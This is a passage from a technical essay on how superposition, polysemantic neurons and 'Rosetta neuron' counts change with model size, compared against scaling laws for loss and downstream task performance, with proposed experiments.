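Dravid and colleagues base their assumption that networks stay in superposition as they grow partly on the work of Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. This work explains the loss curve but not selectivity. Its toy network compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

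y = ReLU(W Wᵀ x + b)

Here x contains the feature values and each row of W represents one feature. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks weights. With positive decay the network left out most features, while with negative decay, which pushes each row towards length 1, it represented all of them.

When superposition is weak, the network stores only the most frequent features perfectly, and the loss comes from the missing ones. If the frequency of the r-th most frequent feature falls as r^(−α), with α above 1, and the network stores m features, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). When superposition is strong, the loss comes from overlaps between features. With many vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. This 1/m scaling holds for a wide range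 of frequency distributions, as long as they are not too skewed.

In OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, the study treated each token as a feature and found that the squared overlaps between token vectors also fall roughly as 1/m. The earlier kurtosis calculation assumed this rate, so the finding makes it more plausible that width alone raises the score.

But the theory predicts nothing about single neurons. Rotating the m compressed numbers leaves the toy network's output unchanged, so no coordinate is special. The token vectors also belong to the residual stream, not an MLP layer. The weight-decay experiments are more relevant to selectivity because they show that a training setting can change the amount of superposition while the data and network size stay the same.

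The theories of Liu's and Dravid's teams could both be right about the same feature. As networks widen, a fairly rare feature might become easier to read from a whole layer but still have no single neuron dedicated to it. Sparse probing could test this. If both are right, a classifier that reads 256 neurons should get better at detecting rare features as models grow, while one that reads only the best single neuron should stay poor.

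### Rare skills and interference

Some theories focus on what larger networks learn, and these fit the evidence on specialization better. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn separate skills in order of how often the data require them, so a larger network has the same skills as a smaller one plus some rarer ones. Liu and colleagues note that models of this kind give the same results as their own weak-superposition case.

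This suggests a rough way to estimate β without counting Rosetta neurons. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the excess loss should fall with an exponent of β − 1. Liu's team uses a published exponent of about 0.35, which would put β at about 1.35. The capacity model would then predict a Rosetta exponent of about 0.74, only slightly above the measured range. However, the estimate assumes that a feature's importance is the same as a skill's frequency, and that the logarithmic version of the capacity model is right.

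*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies the effect of frequency in more detail. In its theory, a network of width N learns several tasks at once, and each task depends on many features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much it contributes to that task. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and that the contributions of each task's features are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01, which falls between the utilities of the common task's ninth feature (0.012) and tenth (0.0099). A network with room for nine features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, while one with room for ten learns the rare task's best feature.

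Size also affects whether a network can retain what it learns. Once a network is wide enough to learn common tasks well, the updates from those tasks become weak. In a narrow network they stay strong and can overwrite rare features. Huang and colleagues showed this by withholding the rare task for many training steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's average frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept building on what they had learned.

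They then trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden ordering, and another was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks and could also solve examples not in the training data.

The team measured interference in the neurons of the first MLP layer that mattered most for the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from other text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the direction that would improve performance on the task, and a spread of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero and the spread was 0.02. Some of this reduction may come from width alone, because neurons in a wider model have more weights, which makes chance cosines smaller.

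This is good evidence that larger models can learn rarer things from the same data, which could help explain why Rosetta neurons shift towards code and mathematics. But the theory determines only which features a network keeps. Any rotation of those features gives the same loss, so each could have its own neuron or be spread over the whole layer. In the OLMo models, too, the team looked for the hidden ordering as a direction in the residual stream, not as a single neuron.

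The researchers could use the same models to test the capacity model directly, because they know exactly how often each invented task occurred. They could find the neuron in each model that best tracks the hidden ordering, and measure how its isolation varies with task frequency and model size.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

All of these theories assume that features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that sharing can also happen when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network's random starting weights may connect two features most strongly to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections, for instance when it includes noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations.

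Whether model size affects how often features share a neuron by chance depends on how fast the number of features grows relative to the number of neurons. As a simplified example, suppose each of 1,000 features lands on a random neuron and stays there. With 1,000 neurons, about 264 will have at least two features. With 10,000 neurons, only about 47 will. If the number of features also grows tenfold, about 2,640 of the 10,000 neurons will have at least two, the same share as in the 1,000-neuron case.

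This may overstate the problem in real data, because sharing increases the training loss when two features appear in the same input. Training can then lower the loss by separating them, and may do so better for features that often occur together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic responses alone can't show which cause produced them. To establish that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, researchers have to recover more features than neurons from its activations.

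Training copies of one network from different random starts could help to separate the two causes of neuron sharing, competition between features and chance. If features compete, the most important ones should have their own neuron in nearly every copy. If sharing is mostly due to chance, any feature, however important, should have its own neuron in some copies and share one in others. Measuring how often important features have their own neuron across copies, at several network sizes, would show whether chance sharing becomes rarer as networks grow.

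## How do these trends compare with scaling laws for loss and task performance?

Scaling laws for loss are the natural standard for judging the neuron-level trends. Researchers have forecast the loss of language models trained with up to 333 times as much compute as any model in the fit, with an average error of about 2% in perplexity. Task performance is much harder to forecast. Dravid and colleagues report good fits for Rosetta neurons but no forecast, and each of their curves has at most six points.

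### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Their formula covers both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants that researchers estimate from their training runs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a simpler sum, known as the Chinchilla law:

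L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Liu and colleagues quote fitted values of α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the second term by about 54%, and a tenfold increase in data reduces the third by about 48%.

Kaplan's team advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data, while Hoffmann's team advised increasing both at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount how later researchers traced this disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models. Tuning mattered most in their own experiments with models of 4 to 268 million parameters. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four training configurations at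 each size, but got an accurate one with 256.

### How far to trust a fit

Hoffmann's team estimated its results in three ways, and the formula above comes from the third. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the published formula did not fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants were rounded enough to bias the predictions. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Since intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of runs, these were at least about 35 times too narrow.

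The practical advice still holds, since the corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the advice robust to changes in the analysis. But the episode shows how easily a fit can look more certain than it is, even with hundreds of runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their conclusions.

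Very different curves can also fit the same runs equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

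These factors are large partly because loss curves are flat. With Hoffmann's exponents and the best balance of model size and data, the loss above the floor is proportional to computation to the power of about −0.15. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore takes about 14 times as much computation. A difference of 0.1 in loss between two forecasts can look small in units of loss but large in units of computation.

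### Forecasts of held-out models

The best-documented forecast comes from Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs by the Marin Community (unrelated to the Delphi scoring system described earlier). FriendliAI's *About Delphi* cites the original report as "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". All the runs follow one recipe. The 81 smallest used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation), and the other seven used between 10²¹ and 10²³.

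*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for those seven runs. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast had an average error of 0.018 in loss, or about 2% in perplexity. A Chinchilla law fitted to the 81 smaller runs had an average error of 0.149, or roughly 15% in perplexity. The paper's own method, a general-purpose prediction model that corrects the Chinchilla law, had an average error of 0.009, but this forecast was reconstructed when the results already existed. Its error was 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.032 at 10²³. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors should grow as the curve is extended further, because any error in the exponent matters more.

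Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, set a stricter standard by working with grids of runs in which size and data vary separately. The larger grid has 404 runs, with 25 model sizes and 55 amounts of data. The Chinchilla law was accurate in the middle of the grid but less so at the corners, where a small model gets a great deal of data or a large one gets little. They therefore added one exponent, k:

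L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law, and extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. For any other k, the benefit of extra data depends on model size, as it does in Kaplan's formula.

The new formula predicted larger models better on both grids. For runs with more parameters than any in the fit, the average error fell from 1.5% to 0.5% on the larger grid and from 0.8% to 0.4% on the smaller one, which has 134 runs. For the few runs beyond the grid in both size and data, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the larger grid, but from 5.2% to 0.7% on the smaller one.

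The Chinchilla law had a 5.2% error even though its R² on the same grid was 0.992, including for held-out runs inside the tested range. The Rosetta curves have a similar R², but only on the points used to fit them, so this R² is weak evidence that the curves will hold outside their range.

These percentage errors are not directly comparable with errors in a neuron count, because loss changes so little. A prediction of no change would be off by only 20% if loss fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but by 90% if a neuron count rose tenfold. A fairer comparison would divide each error by the size of the change.

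### Task performance

A lower loss does not always bring better performance on a particular task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, where smaller models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score about 0.1%. With 70% accuracy per token the score is 2.8%, and with 90% it is 35%. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then appears to jump.

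Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the metric removes some cases of emergence but not all. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance was close to a linear function of the loss, after a simple transformation such as an exponential, for 18 of them (39%). On each of the other 28, performance either got worse as loss decreased, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

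The same task can behave differently in different studies, so the 39% is not a fixed property of language models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models had such similar losses. Neuron studies that cover only three or four model sizes could miss a trend in the same way.

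Task scores are hard to forecast when all the small models score near zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. A standard curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

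To solve this, the team made the problems easier by degrees. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token, with a strength H. Accuracy rises smoothly with H, even for small models, so the team could fit accuracy as a single function of computation and H, then predict the large model's score at H = 0, where it gets no help. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score. Across all the model families and tests evaluated, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

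Something similar could help with neurons. The Rosetta rule classes two neurons as either a match or not. Suppose a JavaScript neuron's correlation with its counterpart is 0.1 in a pair of small models, 0.2 in a medium pair and 0.5 in a large pair, and only 0.5 is high enough to count as a match. In a count of matches, the neuron would appear suddenly in the large pair, while the correlations would show a trend that one could extend to larger models.

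### The trends side by side

The table gives one well-documented case of each trend. The loss row covers the larger grid in *Skaling* and the results of its new formula. The task performance row covers the Delphi models on GSM8K, and the activation ratio row covers the models that Luo and colleagues trained.

| | Range in parameters | Models | Fitted form | Test on held-out models | Known exceptions |
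|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 100 million to 25 billion | 411 runs | Power laws in size and data, plus a floor | 109 runs, with average errors of 0.5% to 2.3% | Poorly tuned small models |
| Task performance | 447 million to 25 billion | 34 | S-shaped curve in computation | 13 points too low, or within 3 points with hints | 28 of 46 tasks in another study |
| Rosetta count | 100 million to 30 billion (language), 80 million to 5 billion (vision) | 21 language, 18 vision | Power law in neurons, exponent 0.5 to 0.7 | None reported | DINOv3 |
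| Rosetta selectivity | Within the same ranges | Six families | None, only a direction | None reported | None reported |
| Activation ratio | 0.1 to 2.4 billion | 11 | A separate curve over training data for each size | A line through five sizes gives 8.1% for the sixth, which had 6.5% | More data lowers it with ReLU but raises it with SiLU |

Each point on a Rosetta count curve takes at least two models, so there is less evidence for that count than the number of models suggests. The lack of known exceptions for selectivity is also weak evidence, because researchers have measured few model families. Dravid's team gives no exponent for either of its selectivity measures.

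### Neurons and parameters as units

The Rosetta exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 are for neurons and Hoffmann's 0.34 is for parameters, so they can't be compared directly. From the smallest language model in the Rosetta study to the largest, the number of parameters rises by a factor of 300, but the number of neurons rises by a factor of only 50.

Parameters grow faster because each neuron has more weights in a wider model. If width and depth grow together, the number of neurons grows with the square of the width and the number of parameters with its cube, so neurons should grow as parameters to the power of about 0.67. The two ranges give nearly the same value:

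log 50 / log 300 ≈ 0.69

Multiplying by 0.69 converts an exponent in neurons to one in parameters, so the Rosetta neuron exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 becomes about 0.34 to 0.48. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 4.9 times as many neurons and 2.2 to 3.0 times as many Rosetta neurons. Rosetta neurons would keep a constant share of the network if their exponent were 1 in neurons, or 0.69 in parameters.

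The lower end of the converted range equals Hoffmann's exponent. This is probably a coincidence, because the converted range describes how a count grows, while Hoffmann's exponent describes how part of the loss shrinks. Even for the same quantity, the exponent depends on how model size is measured. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia models against width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

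### What the neuron-level work lacks

The most obvious omission is a forecast. Dravid's team could make one from its existing data by fitting the Pythia–OPT curve to the three smallest pairs and predicting the result for the largest. The largest pair has about four times as many neurons as the third smallest, so an exponent of 0.5 would imply 2.0 times as many Rosetta neurons, and an exponent of 0.7 would imply 2.6 times as many. This check would be useful but much easier than the Delphi forecast. Extrapolating further would require larger models.

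The study also does not vary data and size separately. All the Pythia models saw the same number of tokens, so the 12-billion-parameter model had about 1/75 as many tokens per parameter as the 160-million-parameter model. As with the activation ratio, this could account for part of the apparent effect of size, and a developer who increases data along with size might get a different exponent. Videau and colleagues' result makes this a serious possibility, since size and data interact even for loss.

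The study covers only models with up to about 32 billion parameters, and none of them has had post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Dravid and colleagues leave the effect of post-training on shared neurons to future work. The hinted scaling laws, by contrast, include several post-trained model families.

### Does a neuron-level trend add anything to the loss?

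As with the shift towards code, any neuron-level trend with size might be a trend with loss. Task performance often follows loss more closely than size. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite several studies in which models with the same loss did about equally well on tasks, despite differing in size and amount of training data. They add that this relationship is far from absolute. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes a stronger version, based on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design.

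If the Rosetta count also depends only on loss, it can still help explain how networks work, but it will not improve a forecast that already uses the loss. The count may not depend only on loss, however. Rotating a layer, as Bau's team did, changes what every neuron responds to without changing the loss. Luo's ReLU and SiLU models reached similar losses with very different activation ratios. Within one model family and one training recipe, neuron properties could still change along with loss.

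The existing curves can't show whether the Rosetta count depends on loss or on model size. Each larger Pythia model has a lower loss than the one before, so the count would probably follow a smooth curve against either. To separate the two, researchers need models of equal loss but different size.

Under Hoffmann's formula, two models of different sizes can reach the same loss if the larger one is trained on less data. Suppose that limited size and limited data each add 0.2 to the smaller model's loss. In a model with four times as many parameters, the part due to size is about 0.125, so the part due to data can rise to 0.275 without changing the total. The larger model therefore reaches the same loss with about a third of the data.

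The test would compare three models from one family: a fully trained small model, a fully trained large one, and a large one whose training stopped when its loss equalled the small model's. It should match all three with the same reference model from another family, because the Rosetta count depends on both models in a pair. Suppose the small model has 5,000 Rosetta neurons and the fully trained large one has 9,000. The count follows loss if the large model with shortened training has about 5,000, and size if it has about 9,000. A number in between would mean that both matter.

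The partly trained Pythia models suggested earlier for the shift towards code would do for a first attempt. However, developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, and a copy from the middle of a run has not had this reduction. It may therefore differ from a finished model in more than the amount of data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, lowering the learning rate cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. It would be better to do a separate, complete run for each amount of data, lowering the learning rate at the end, and to repeat each run from several random starts to see how much the count varies by chance.

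The same three models could show whether selectivity and the shift towards code depend on loss or size, once researchers correct kurtosis for width.

Neuron-level measures could be most useful for tasks that loss predicts poorly. Researchers could compare pairs of models with the same loss but different scores on one of the 28 irregular tasks, using sparse probing to check whether only the better model has a neuron that detects a feature the task depends on. If this were regularly true, neuron-level measures would provide information that loss does not.
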